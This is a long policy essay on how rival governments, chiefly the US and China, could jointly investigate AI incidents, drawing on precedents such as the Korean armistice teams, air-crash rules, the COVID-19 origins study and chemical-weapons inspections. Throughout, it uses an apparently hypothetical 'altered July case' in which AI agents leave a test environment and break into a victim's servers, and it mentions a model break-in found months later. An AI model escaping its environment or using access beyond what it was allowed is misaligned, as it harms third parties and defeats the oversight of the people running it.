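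An intermediary between Washington and Beijing would become a prime target for spies, since its staff and computers would hold secrets that each government wanted. It should therefore read the material where it is held and take away only its report. The material's holder could still deceive the intermediary with incomplete data, and the intermediary might be slower to notice than a hostile expert who expected deceit.

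Neither government could check the conclusions without seeing the evidence, but Beijing, as the requesting state, could test how thorough the intermediary had been. Before the visit, Beijing could hold back a few dozen commands from the victim's records, and afterwards ask the intermediary when each one occurred and which agent sent it. Correct answers would show that the intermediary had seen the real logs for those moments and read them with some care. They would not prove that it was right about why the agent acted as it did, so Beijing would have to decide whether to trust the people who read the logs on that question.

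## Choosing the investigators and writing the findings

Two rival governments could staff an investigation with equal numbers of their own people, with their own people under a neutral chair, or with outside experts from a standing roster. An equal split is the easiest to negotiate because neither side can outvote the other. But the two sides can examine the same evidence and give opposite accounts of the incident, as happened in Korea.

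### The Korean observer teams

The *Armistice Agreement for the Restoration of the South Korean State* (1953) stopped the fighting in the Korean War and created a demilitarised zone between the armies. A Military Armistice Commission supervised the zone. The American-led United Nations Command appointed five of its members, and North Korea and China appointed the other five. The agreement required the commission to operate "without a chairman". Ten Joint Observer Teams, each with four to six officers drawn equally from the two sides, investigated reported violations. The senior commission member on either side could dispatch a team without the other side's consent. The US-China proposals for AI incidents contain no right this strong. In practice, though, half of every team took orders from the other side and could stay away.

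*The Frontlines of Freedom* (Hahn, 2022) traces the history of the teams through their reports and the commission's transcripts. The officers investigated border crossings, shootings, suspected spies and illegal fortifications. Within six months of the armistice the two sides had abolished the teams' weekly reports, and by 1955 they had cut the number of teams from ten to five. Between 1966 and 1968, when the clashes were at their worst, North Korea refused all but one of 40 proposed investigations.

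The exception followed a firefight on 5 April 1967 near Guard Post Ouellette, a UN Command position about 50 metres from the line dividing the zone. Some North Korean soldiers had crossed the line, and five North Koreans died in about 50 minutes of shooting. Officers from both sides surveyed the ground the next day. On the 7th, a UN Command colonel and a North Korean lieutenant colonel each read out a prepared statement, and the joint report reproduced both. Each side then announced that the investigation had proved it right. Hahn could not tell from the UN Command's account who fired first. The two sides also argued about which of them had asked for the inquiry, because asking first was a way of accusing the other.

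Hahn attributes the split to how the teams were made up and how they reported. No team member was assigned to test one side's claims against the other's. A fixed list of questions would have helped a little, since both officers would have had to say where the bodies lay and which direction the bullets had come from. Even that evidence was incomplete, because North Korea had taken back one of the bodies during the night.

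Cooperation then broke down. The United Nations Command (1968) reported to the Security Council that its half of a joint team had gone to a guard post that April, displaying yellow identification flags, and that North Korean troops had refused to join them and fired machine guns at the post. The command also asked for suggestions about other ways to investigate. The report is one party's account and describes the year's incidents as unprovoked, whereas Hahn notes that South Korean forces had also raided the North in 1966.

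The armistice also set up a supervisory commission of neutral states, but this did not solve the problem. The UN Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland, and the communist side nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. The commission could investigate only outside the demilitarised zone, and with two members nominated by each side, it had no tie-breaker either.

### A neutral chair, or a roster

A neutral chair with a casting vote lets an inquiry reach findings even when the two states' investigators disagree. In the Dogger Bank inquiry, admirals from three other countries sat beside the British and Russian ones, so Russia's dissent could not prevent a report. But a casting vote makes the choice of chair the main dispute, and the government that expects the findings to go against it can object to every candidate.

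A protocol could lower those stakes by giving the chair control of the procedure but no vote on the cause. The chair would decide which questions the members had to answer, order any reasonable test that either side requested, and write the draft. The national members would record their own views on any point they could not agree on. At Guard Post Ouellette, a chair with these powers could at least have made both officers answer the same questions.

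The main reason to keep a roster is speed. The UN Secretary-General keeps a list of government-nominated experts and laboratories to investigate alleged chemical or biological attacks. In August 2013 a team under this system, led by the Swedish scientist Åke Sellström, was already in Damascus to look into earlier allegations when rockets struck the suburb of Ghouta. The team reached the area five days later. Within a month of the attack it reported that the rockets had carried the nerve agent sarin, though its mandate did not allow it to say who had fired them.

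An AI roster would need more upkeep. Sarin does not change from year to year, but someone who left an AI laboratory two years ago may never have used the software that ran the agent in question. Members would need regular exercises on current systems, and companies would have to give them access. One possible candidate is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report. The advisory panel for its first edition included nominees from about thirty countries, including China. Singapore brought American and Chinese researchers together in 2025 to agree on priorities for AI safety research, and it would be a natural place to look for a chair. However, surveying published research is different work from searching a company's logs for signs of tampering.

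For a US-China inquiry, a mixture of these looks better than any one alone. Each country could send three or four technical members. The chair could come from a list both countries had approved beforehand, and two or three specialists in subjects such as computer forensics could come from the roster. The roster members would matter most when the two national groups disagreed about a technical point, because their view would show outsiders whether the disagreement was real.

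### People who know the models and people who can speak for a state

The national members are hard to choose because of the gap Xiao describes between technical expertise and political authority. Asia Society finds the same gap inside both governments, where the agencies with political power mostly cannot test a model themselves. A diplomat could sign the report without being able to spot an odd line in a log, while an OpenAI engineer who could explain that line within minutes could not commit the United States to anything.

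The likely bodies had these roles in mid-2026:

| Body | Role | Use in an inquiry | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Treasury | Its secretary, Scott Bessent, leads the AI talks with China | Political backing | Small staff, not traditionally an AI agency |
| US State Department | Handles arms control and runs the American end of the nuclear risk reduction channel | Formal head of the delegation | Does not test models |
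| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Tests models under voluntary agreements with leading companies | Core technical members | Cannot compel a company to cooperate |
| National Security Agency | Assesses cyber threats, using secret intelligence | Advice to the American side | Its director also heads US Cyber Command, so Beijing might regard it as a suspect |
| Chinese foreign ministry | Led China's side of the 2024 AI talks | Formal head of the delegation | Lacks technical staff |
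| Cyberspace Administration of China | Regulates AI services and requires security assessments | Obtaining records from Chinese companies | Its head is also a deputy head of the party's propaganda department |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Evaluates models and has published a framework for managing their risks | Core technical members | No authority over other companies |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Links research institutes, several of which test models | Nominating experts | Does no testing itself |

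The two countries' technical bodies differ in structure and in their ties to developers. CAISI is a government agency with working relationships inside the American companies. The China AI Safety and Development Association is a network, and Asia Society sees no sign that Chinese evaluators are as closely integrated with Chinese developers. Chinese investigators might therefore know less about how a company keeps its records, even when the company is Chinese.

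CAISI's expertise also does not make its position secure. In June 2026 officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its evaluations while the administration implemented a new executive order. A similar instruction could halt a joint inquiry partway through if the inquiry depended on CAISI's staff. The protocol should name the offices that will supply members and give those members authority to finish the report once an inquiry has begun.

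Elmgren and Koh suggest borrowing from the American nuclear risk reduction centre, where a State Department director has a military deputy. An AI version could have a director from the State Department and a deputy from CAISI. The same pairing would suit an investigating delegation, because the diplomat could negotiate access and the CAISI official could judge how useful that access was. It would still leave out the companies. Investigators need the companies' engineers but can hardly treat them as impartial colleagues.

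### Conflicts of interest and personal risk

Most people qualified to investigate an advanced model have worked for a company that makes one, own shares in one, or need its permission to do their research. The White House pushed out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over CAISI in April 2026, because of his time at the company. A protocol that applied that standard would exclude a large share of qualified Americans. It could instead exclude people with a current stake in the company under investigation or a direct competitor, and anyone who took part in the incident or has publicly blamed a government for it. Everyone else would declare their past jobs and funding.

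When someone has essential knowledge of an incident but also a stake in the findings, investigators should question that person as a witness, keep them off the team and write the findings without them. The international team that studied the origins of COVID-19 in 2021 included Peter Daszak, whose New York organisation, EcoHealth Alliance, had funded research on bat viruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Few outsiders knew the institute as well as he did. But he also had an obvious interest in seeing it cleared, and his presence gave critics an easy reason to dismiss the team's view on whether a laboratory accident had caused the pandemic.

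Governments can also stall by objecting to individual investigators. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this by having states raise objections when they receive the general list of inspectors, so a state that later faces a challenge inspection cannot strike names from the team. It also requires states to issue inspectors visas in advance, valid for at least two years, and gives inspectors immunities like those of diplomats. These rules would transfer easily to a roster of investigators for AI incidents.

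Immunity would matter to the scientists. Under the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022, American prosecutors charged the MIT engineer Gang Chen over his links with China, then dropped the case a year later. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers to avoid travel to the United States. The same year, China reportedly stopped an American Commerce Department employee on a private visit from leaving the country. Investigators who have read a rival's secret logs would have more to fear than any of these people, so the immunity should cover arrest, exit bans and searches of their working papers.

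None of this protects investigators from their own governments. Chinese authorities closed Zhang Yongzhen's laboratory in Shanghai for "rectification" in January 2020, the day after his team published the first genome of the new coronavirus without official permission. A Chinese member who signed a finding against China would have reason to fear similar treatment. American members could lose contracts or security clearances if they helped exonerate China. The report could list the team's members and their interests without revealing who supported each finding. This would protect individuals only where more than one person on each side could plausibly have supported it.

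### How civil aviation does it

Air-crash investigators have long worked with foreign officials and with the companies whose products may have failed. Their rules are in *Annex 13* (2016) to the Chicago Convention, the civil aviation treaty administered by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. The country where an aircraft crashes normally runs the investigation. The countries of the aircraft's registration, operator, designer and manufacturer may each appoint an accredited representative, who can examine the wreckage, see the relevant evidence, suggest questions for witnesses and take part in reading the flight recorders. A country whose citizens died may send an expert with narrower rights.

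The accredited representative can bring advisers, usually including engineers from the manufacturer. This works well when the experts lack the authority to represent their government. Boeing's engineers explain the aircraft, while a government investigator speaks for the United States and is responsible for what the engineers do. In an AI inquiry, OpenAI's staff could likewise advise the American members without becoming investigators themselves.

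ICAO's Annex 13 makes accident prevention the sole purpose of these investigations and rules out using them to apportion blame or liability. This encourages people to talk, but a state may still dispute a finding that reflects badly on it. After EgyptAir Flight 990 crashed into the Atlantic in 1999, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that the relief first officer's control inputs had caused the crash but did not determine why he made them. Egypt rejected the finding and argued that the cause was mechanical. A report on an AI incident would meet the same reaction if it found that an attack order had been typed from a ministry account, even if the investigators carefully avoided the word "blame".

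Annex 13 also has a useful rule about disagreement. The investigating country sends its draft to the other participating countries for comment. According to ICAO, if comments arrive within sixty days, the investigating country must either include their substance in the report or, if the commenting country wishes, append them. A dissenting government can't block the report, but readers should be able to see its objection. When Ethiopia published its final report on the 2019 crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, however, the NTSB complained that the report linked to an outdated version of its comments instead of attaching them, and published the comments itself. An AI protocol should give each side an explicit right to publish its own comments, in case the report omits them.

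After a plane crash, the wreckage is in the country that investigates, but this would not hold for every AI incident. In the altered July case, the harm would have occurred in China and the best evidence would have been in the United States. If the country where the harm occurred led the inquiry, China would be in charge without controlling the records, and if the country with the machines led, the suspected side would investigate itself. This is another reason to make a neutral chair responsible for the draft.

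### The China Eastern crash

The United States and China have worked together under Annex 13 on a crash that may have been deliberate. On 21 March 2022 a China Eastern Boeing 737-800 dived into a hillside in Guangxi, killing all 132 people on board. China led the investigation. The Associated Press's *New data on 2022 China plane crash suggests cockpit struggle* (2026) explains that the NTSB took part because of its skill with flight recorders and because American companies had made the aircraft and its engines.

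The technical cooperation worked. The NTSB's laboratory in Washington read the damaged flight data recorder and had a report ready by 1 July 2022. It also recovered four recordings from the cockpit voice recorder. The NTSB sent those recordings to China and did not keep a copy (Regan, *Flight data bolsters claim China Eastern plane was deliberately crashed in 2022*).

The flight data became public only on 1 May 2026, when the NTSB released its report after a public records request. While the aircraft was cruising at 29,000 feet, both fuel switches moved to the cutoff position and the engines slowed. A pilot has to pull each switch out before moving it, so an accidental knock is unlikely to have moved them. The control wheel then moved back and forth, which a former NTSB investigator thought looked like a struggle. The flight data recorder lost power at 26,000 feet, but the voice recorder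 had a battery and kept running. The best evidence about who moved the switches is therefore probably in the voice recordings, which only China holds.

China's aviation regulator had published no final report by the time of the American release, although international guidelines call for one within about a year. It last issued an update in 2024 and published nothing on the next two anniversaries of the crash, according to Reuters' *Plane crash still unsolved after four years* (2026). The regulator has denied that the crash was intentional and, as Hall reported, complained that speculation had "gravely misled the public". It also cited national security in refusing a request for information, according to AirlineGeeks' *Report on Deadly Crash Withheld Over National Security Concerns*.

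The public knows about the fuel switches because of American law. Annex 13 forbids participating states from releasing investigation documents without the investigating state's consent. But a US statute, reproduced by ICAO in a document on American practice, requires the NTSB to release its records of a foreign investigation when the final report appears or two years after the accident, whichever comes first. *MU5735 Files Released Under FOIA*, an anonymous website, reproduces what appear to be emails from March 2024 in which an NTSB investigator warned her Chinese counterpart about this requirement and said she would prefer China to publish the data in its own final report. If the emails are genuine, Beijing had been warned, but it may still have concluded that evidence it shows to Americans will eventually reach the newspapers.

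An AI protocol could avoid both problems. Each side, or the neutral chair, should keep a sealed copy of everything the team examines, so that no government has the only recording. The parties should also agree at the start when the report will come out and what happens to the evidence if the report does not.

The case also suggests that a no-blame rule is weakest when rival governments need it most. If the recorder had shown a cracked part, China would have had little to lose by publishing the findings. ICAO amended Annex 13 in March 2026, and in describing the changes it referred to recent accidents in which suspected unlawful interference raised doubts about whether investigators could work independently. A state may now hand the investigation to another country or invite ICAO or third countries to observe. These measures are optional, so a government that wants to suppress a report can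 decline them.

### The COVID-19 origins study

The World Health Organization (WHO) had no rulebook like Annex 13 when it set out to study the origins of COVID-19 in China. The World Health Assembly called for the study in May 2020, and two WHO experts travelled to China in July to negotiate its terms. By then the pandemic was months old, and the US president was already blaming Beijing for it. Under the terms, Chinese scientists would carry out the first studies, international experts would review and build on them, and China would have a say in choosing those experts.

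The joint team had 17 Chinese and 17 international members. The international members arrived in Wuhan on 14 January 2021 and stayed four weeks, the first two in quarantine. They asked for anonymised individual records of 174 people known to have fallen ill in December 2019, but Dominic Dwyer, an Australian member, said Chinese officials gave them a summary instead. Chinese scientists had also searched some 76,000 records of earlier respiratory illness and picked out 92 possible cases. Blood tests on 67 of these people about a year later found no sign of past infection. The international members thought a less restrictive search might have found more cases, but they could not run one themselves.

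The team weighed four explanations. For each, it listed arguments for and against, then chose a point on a scale from "extremely unlikely" to "very likely":

- A virus passing to humans through an intermediate animal: likely to very likely.
- A virus passing directly from its original animal host: possible to likely.
- Frozen food carrying the virus into the market: possible.
- A laboratory incident: extremely unlikely.

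The last rating on the scale reflected a negotiation as well as the evidence. Peter Ben Embarek, the WHO scientist who led the international side, told Danish television that August that his Chinese counterparts had at first resisted any mention of a laboratory. He said they accepted it on condition that the report recommended no specific further studies of that explanation. The international team had spent a few hours at the Wuhan Institute of Virology and had neither the mandate nor the records to audit it.

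When the report came out on 30 March 2021, WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said the assessment of a laboratory incident had not been extensive enough. The United States and 13 other governments complained of delays and of missing original data and samples. In July China rejected WHO's plan for a second phase that would have included laboratory audits.

WHO then turned to a standing group of outside experts, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens. In its June 2025 report, the group concluded that most of the available evidence favoured a natural spillover from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. It said it could neither investigate nor exclude a laboratory accident, because China had not supplied the information it needed. The group had asked for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, more detail on animals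 in Wuhan's markets, and records of research and safety at the city's laboratories. One member resigned from the group, and three asked WHO to remove their names from the report.

The two reports agree on what probably happened, but the later one describes the unexamined explanation far more honestly. The joint team called it "extremely unlikely," which implied that scientists had looked into it and found little. The team should have been able to write that it had not obtained enough evidence to judge, but its scale did not include that option. Although the outside group had no more power to obtain the missing records, it could write this because it did not need China's agreement on the wording.

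Teams split equally between the two sides failed in opposite ways in Korea and Wuhan. The officers in Korea had no reason to compromise, so they produced two incompatible statements. The scientists in Wuhan had to publish one text, and they agreed on wording that hid how little they knew about one of the explanations.

### The form of an AI report

A joint AI report should let the investigators agree where they can without pushing them to agree elsewhere. It needs four parts, which for the altered July case might contain entries like these:

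| Part | What goes in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed facts | Statements both sides accept, with the records behind each | Agents on OpenAI's machines entered the victim's servers between 11 and 13 July |
| Disputed facts | Each side's version, its evidence, and the test that could decide between them | Whether staff who saw the alert on 27 June realised that agents could leave the test environment |
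| Missing evidence | What investigators requested, who held it, why they did not get it, and which findings this weakens | The internal prototype, which OpenAI had encrypted, so nobody could replay its behaviour |
| Confidence | A rating for each finding, with the reason | No order to attack in the agents' instructions: low, because only OpenAI's own transcripts support it |

The part on disputed facts is meant to prevent a repeat of Guard Post Ouellette. Each side would have to answer the other's evidence and say what would change its mind, not just read out a statement. The chair would draft every part except the two sides' own versions. A government could attach a dissent but could not remove an entry from the list of missing evidence.

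Both sides need to agree on what the confidence ratings mean before an incident. "High" could mean that independent records agree and that the side the finding helps did not control all of them. The finding that the break-in happened would rate "high" if the victim's server logs matched OpenAI's. "Moderate" could cover findings that rest on one side's records, if that side had lodged hashes of them before the incident came to light. "Low" could cover findings that rest on records their owner had time to edit. Investigators should also have to rate any explanation they have not examined as "not assessed".

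The investigators have a better chance of agreeing on how strongly a piece of evidence favours one explanation over another than on the probability that a government ordered the attack. That probability depends on how much each side distrusted the other beforehand, which they cannot settle from logs, so they should not try to agree on a single figure.

Suppose the logs contain no order to attack. If the incident was an accident, investigators would expect to find none. If Washington ordered the attack, they might still put the chance of finding none at 80%, because the company had days to edit the files. An official in Beijing who had considered the two explanations equally likely should then lower the chance of an ordered attack only slightly, from 50% to 0.8 ÷ (1 + 0.8), or about 44%.

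If the company had lodged hashes every day, that 80% might fall to 10%. The remaining 10% allows for a state that had planned the deception from the start. The same official's estimate would then drop to about 9%, and a more suspicious colleague who began at 90% would end at about 47%. These percentages are invented, and real investigators would argue about them. The report could print each side's figure and reasons, and let each government combine them with its own suspicions.

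## Deadlines, refusals and disputes

A government can defeat an inquiry through delay alone, because records may expire while officials discuss who can see them. A protocol therefore needs deadlines and a rule for what happens when someone misses one. The US-China agreement of September 2026 has neither. EconoTimes reported that Bessent wants each side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models, but neither government has said how many hours would count as prompt.

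### Six clocks

An inquiry needs deadlines for notifying the other government, freezing the evidence, sharing the first evidence, giving investigators access, issuing an interim statement and publishing a final report. Existing rules help mainly with notification.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 after serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Takes effect in stages |
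| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | 72 hours | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| China's cybersecurity incident rules | Network operators, for the more serious incidents | 4 hours; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | In force |
| Annex 13 | The country investigating an air crash | Preliminary report in 30 days, final report in 12 months if possible | In force |

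The AI and cybersecurity rules require companies to report to their own authorities, so a developer could meet every deadline without the other government hearing anything. Under a protocol, the government that received the report would then have to pass it on. If Washington took 24 hours to pass on a report filed at New York's deadline, Beijing would hear four days after the company identified the incident. Under California's ordinary deadline, it would hear after 16 days. The Chinese rules set much shorter deadlines, but they were written with attacks on networks in mind, and it is unclear whether they would cover a Chinese AI agent's break-in abroad.

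Some of these reporting deadlines might never start to run. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both require confirmed harm in most cases before a developer has to report. Under SB 53, developers don't have to report even the theft of model weights unless it leads to death, injury or property damage.

A deadline's starting point matters as much as its length. OpenAI's clock could have started with the alert on 27 June, the suspicious activity it detected on 19 July, or the conclusion it reached the next day. The freeze should start at the first reasonable suspicion, because a needless freeze uses little more than storage. Notice to a rival can wait until the company thinks its system was probably responsible, because a false alarm could itself do harm.

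A workable set of deadlines might be:

- Notice: 24 hours after a government learns that a system on its territory was probably responsible.
- Freeze: 48 hours after the company recognises that its system may be involved, or after the other state asks, whichever comes first.
- First evidence: 5 days after the request. This would include hashes, the model versions involved and a list of the records that exist.
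- Access: 14 days after the request, starting with the records nobody disputes.
- Interim statement: 30 days after the request, and every 30 days after that.
- Final report: six months after the request, or a published explanation of the delay.

Negotiators could borrow from the European Commission's draft guidance when writing the terms of the freeze. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), a law firm's summary of that guidance, lists changes that could spoil a later analysis, such as replacing components involved in the incident, overwriting datasets, disabling monitoring tools and modifying log files. In the draft, the Commission also expects companies to answer the authorities' questions within 24 hours. That seems too fast for a rival government's questions, because lawyers and security officials would want to read them first.

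The monthly statements also have a European model. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, calls for updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving a serious incident. Six months allows more time because investigators from rival states will spend some of it on disputes.

### The 24 days in the Iran deal

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers contained a timetable for disputes over access. It covered places that Iran had not declared as nuclear sites but where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) suspected nuclear work. The steps were as follows:

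1. The agency explained its concern to Iran and asked for clarification. This step had no deadline.
2. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the agency could request access in writing and give its reasons. Iran could offer another way to settle the matter.
3. If they had found no solution 14 days after the request, the dispute went to a Joint Commission made up of Iran, the six powers and the European Union.
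4. The commission had 7 days to advise on what Iran should do, by consensus or by the votes of at least five of its eight members.
5. Iran had 3 days to carry out the decision.

The Iran nuclear deal's dispute process relied heavily on its voting rule. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU together had exactly the five votes needed for a decision. Iran Watch's *How Will Inspections Work in Iran under the Nuclear Deal?* points out that Iran, China and Russia therefore could not block a decision without a Western vote. Iran accepted this in exchange for sanctions relief. Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to accept a body in which the other's friends have a built-in majority, and a commission of just the two of them would deadlock at one vote each.

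Critics thought that 24 days was too long and that the real delay would be longer. The Algemeiner's *Iran Could Stall IAEA Inspectors More Than 78 Days Under Nuclear Deal* added to this total another round of disputes, in which the commission, foreign ministers and a non-binding advisory board could each take 15 days. It also objected that Iran could prolong the first step indefinitely, for instance by questioning the intelligence behind the agency's concern. An article from the Israeli research institute INSS noted that only the agency could start the process and that any one of the parties could derail it.

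No one is known to have taken a dispute through the full 24 days. In 2020, however, the agency used its ordinary inspection powers to seek access to two Iranian sites, and Iran refused for about seven months. When inspectors eventually took samples, they still found traces of uranium. Uranium particles are extremely hard to clean up, and supporters of the deal had relied on this when they defended the 24 days. An expired log leaves no comparable trace, so negotiators who copied the timetable into an AI protocol would allow the same delay without the lasting evidence that made it tolerable.

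### Challenge inspections that nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention is much faster. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for clarification, which is due within 10 days, or go straight to a challenge inspection. The convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* and a technical annex set out the procedure. The requesting state sends its request and supporting information to the OPCW's director-general and Executive Council at the same time. The director-general must notify the suspected state at least 12 hours before the inspectors land.

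The council can stop the inspection only within 12 hours of receiving the request, and only if three-quarters of all its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The requesting and suspected states take no part in the decision. The council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. If both states have seats, 39 members remain, and the inspection goes ahead if nine of them vote against stopping it or abstain. The side that wants to prevent access therefore has to find the votes, whereas in the Iran deal the side that wanted access had to find them.

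Under the annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host state must start recording vehicles leaving the site no later than 12 hours after the inspectors land. It must bring the inspectors to the edge of the site within 36 hours of landing. It can then negotiate over what they see inside, but it must let them in within 108 hours of landing. With the minimum notice, inspectors may wait five days between giving warning and gaining access, but monitoring of the exits starts while access is still being negotiated. An AI protocol should likewise require the host to stop deleting data before the two sides have agreed on access.

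No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention is known to have requested a challenge inspection in almost three decades, even though the United States has accused other members of violations. After a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma on 7 April 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites a week later. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), a law-journal article, argues that they should have requested an inspection instead.

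States likely have several reasons not to request an inspection. A request has to include the information behind the suspicion, which may expose a spy or an intercepted message. If the inspectors find nothing, the suspected state can say that they cleared it, even if it moved the evidence beforehand. It can also respond with a request of its own. Quiet consultations carry less risk of embarrassment.

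The same fears would apply to a request for an AI laboratory's logs. They should be weaker at the lowest level, where one state asks the other only to suspend deletion or to lodge hashes, because such a request involves no accusation and reveals little. If officials made these small requests routinely, a larger one would be less of a shock. The convention also allows its council to consider whether a state that abused the procedure should pay some of the cost, and an AI protocol could include a similar rule.

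### Inspection and dispute clauses in draft AI treaties

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is the most detailed public draft with such clauses, though it goes much further than fact-finding and would halt the development of AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. A state concerned about another's compliance would notify it, and the other state would have to acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and clarify the matter within 5 days. The drafters halved the Chemical Weapons Convention's 10 days because digital developments spread so quickly, and they think even 5 days may be too long.

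The draft also allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. Once an Executive Council approves one, the inspected state must grant access within 24 hours. In the meantime, other parties may watch the site and inspect people and vehicles leaving it. The inspectors must be acceptable to both the requesting and the inspected state.

But the council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so a single member could block it. This reverses the chemical convention's rule. If the United States and China both had seats, each could block inspections of itself. The 24-hour deadline would also begin only after the council's decision, and the inspection clause sets no time limit for that decision. Consensus may be necessary to get both countries to sign. A fact-finding protocol would be safer if the freeze and the first evidence followed automatically from a request and only more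 intrusive access required approval.

If the council found a violation, it could require more monitoring, make a state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which include sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. The drafters regard this threat as central to a ban on superintelligence. The same threat would ruin a fact-finding protocol, because few governments would hand over logs that might be used to justify bombing their data centres.

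Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, is less optimistic about enforcement. He notes that the literature expects violations to lead to sanctions or referral to the UN Security Council, or imagines a system in which each side holds a key that can halt the other's AI hardware. In his analysis, he assumes that no such system exists and that great powers comply mainly to avoid damaging their reputations.

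A state can also avoid an inquiry by leaving the agreement. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two North Korean sites, and the next month North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. For a treaty limiting AI, Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal, based on how quickly a country outside the treaty could build a large data centre. Four months would not cover a six-month inquiry, so the protocol should keep a withdrawing state's duties in force for any incident already under investigation.

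### A calendar for one incident

The following calendar is illustrative. It assumes that a company deletes each log entry after 30 days, a common default for customers' data, and needs 12 days to recognise its own system as the source. OpenAI took that long in July, counting from the day its agents reached the public internet. It also assumes that the other state asks for access on the day of recognition, that the dispute takes the full 24 days of the Iran procedure, and that the company obeys a freeze.

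| Day | Without a freeze | With a freeze 48 hours after recognition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The break-in begins | The break-in begins |
| 12 | The company recognises its system; the access dispute starts | The same |
| 14 | Deletion continues on schedule | Deletion stops, with every entry since day 0 intact |
| 30 | The entries from day 0 disappear | Nothing is lost |
| 36 | The dispute ends, and the entries from days 0 to 5 are gone | The dispute ends, and investigators can read everything |

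The agents' unauthorised activity in July ran from the 8th to the 13th, days 0 to 5 on this calendar. If OpenAI had deleted those logs after 30 days, they would have been gone by the time the investigators gained access. The duty to preserve logs must therefore begin before anyone decides a dispute over access, and no objection to access should suspend it.

Faster arbitration alone would not reliably fix this. With these figures, a dispute would have to end in less than 18 days to save the earliest entries, and if the company took 25 days to recognise its system, only five days would be left. A 48-hour freeze works as long as the company recognises its system in less than 28 days. Anthropic took about seven months to find one of its models' break-ins, so in some incidents any freeze that waits for recognition will come too late, unless the company keeps its logs much longer.

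The victim's government can often act sooner. In the altered July case, Beijing could have asked Washington on 16 July, day 8, to have all the major developers stop deleting agent logs for certain dates. If they had done so within 48 hours, the evidence would have been safe by day 10, before OpenAI suspected anything. Such a hold would mean keeping some customers' data longer than they had agreed to, so it should expire after perhaps 60 days unless a match is found, and nobody should be able to read the data in the meantime.

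### What can follow a refusal

If the evidence is safe but the responding state won't let anyone see part of it, the investigators could first refer the dispute to named officials in both capitals, who would have a week to settle it. Some refusals will come from a cautious company lawyer or a junior official, and a minister can overrule them. Referral is also an easy way to stall, so the investigators should keep examining the rest of the evidence while they wait. Sending the dispute to the Security Council would achieve little, because both countries have a veto there.

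If the officials can't agree, a neutral referee could decide a limited question, such as whether a blacked-out passage concerns an unpatched software flaw. The referee would read the passage on the holder's premises and report only yes or no.

The joint report's list of missing evidence would publicly record what the state withheld, without requiring an agreement or a ruling. It should also mention any substitute the state offered. The chemical convention already requires a final inspection report to assess how much access the inspectors received and to record any refusal by the inspected state to admit an observer from the requesting state. Governments would probably find such a record uncomfortable but tolerable, since it leaves readers to judge the excuse for themselves.

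The most serious consequence of failing to produce a record is an adverse inference from its absence. The International Court of Justice faced this problem in its first case.

### The Corfu Channel case

On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, in the channel between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. More than 40 sailors died. Britain blamed Albania, which denied laying the mines or knowing about them. The evidence of what Albanian officials had known was in Albania, where Britain could not look for it.

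In its judgment of April 1949, the court held that Albania's control over its territory by itself neither proved that it knew about the mines nor shifted the burden of proof. But exclusive control can prevent a victim from obtaining direct proof, so the court allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". The inferences still had to leave no room for reasonable doubt.

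The judges relied mainly on Albania's close watch over the channel and on the conclusion of naval experts, who visited the coast, that Albanian lookouts should have noticed anyone laying the mines. The court never established who had laid them, but by 11 votes to 5 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about the danger and had warned nobody.

The court asked Britain for the naval orders given to the ships, which might have shown whether they were making an innocent passage or a show of force. Britain refused, citing naval secrecy. The court would not draw any conclusion from the refusal that differed from what the ships' actions showed, and it found that the October passage had not violated Albania's sovereignty.

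The judges were therefore willing to reason from surrounding evidence when one state controlled the direct proof, but they did not treat a refusal as proof in itself. An AI protocol could follow them by allowing an adverse inference only under these conditions:

- The investigators asked for a specific record, and other evidence indicates that it existed when the freeze began.
- The state or its company could have produced the record but offered no adequate substitute, such as a supervised reading.
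- The inference concerns only what that record would have shown, and it fits the rest of the evidence.

If OpenAI had withheld its agents' instructions for 11 July, for example, investigators could have declined to accept that the instructions forbade the break-in, but they could not have concluded that the White House ordered it. A refusal is weaker evidence of guilt when innocent states would often refuse too, so the protocol should also list items that a state may always withhold without penalty, starting with model weights.

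The Corfu Channel case also involved a state taking evidence without permission. Three weeks after the explosions, the Royal Navy swept the channel without Albania's consent and recovered mines, which Britain argued it needed to secure as evidence. The court unanimously held that the operation violated Albanian sovereignty, although it still relied on the mines in finding against Albania. The equivalent in an AI incident would be hacking into a developer's servers to copy the logs. A protocol should treat this as a breach, because it could look like a second attack and would leave the logs with no trustworthy chain of custody.

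### Would either state accept a referee?

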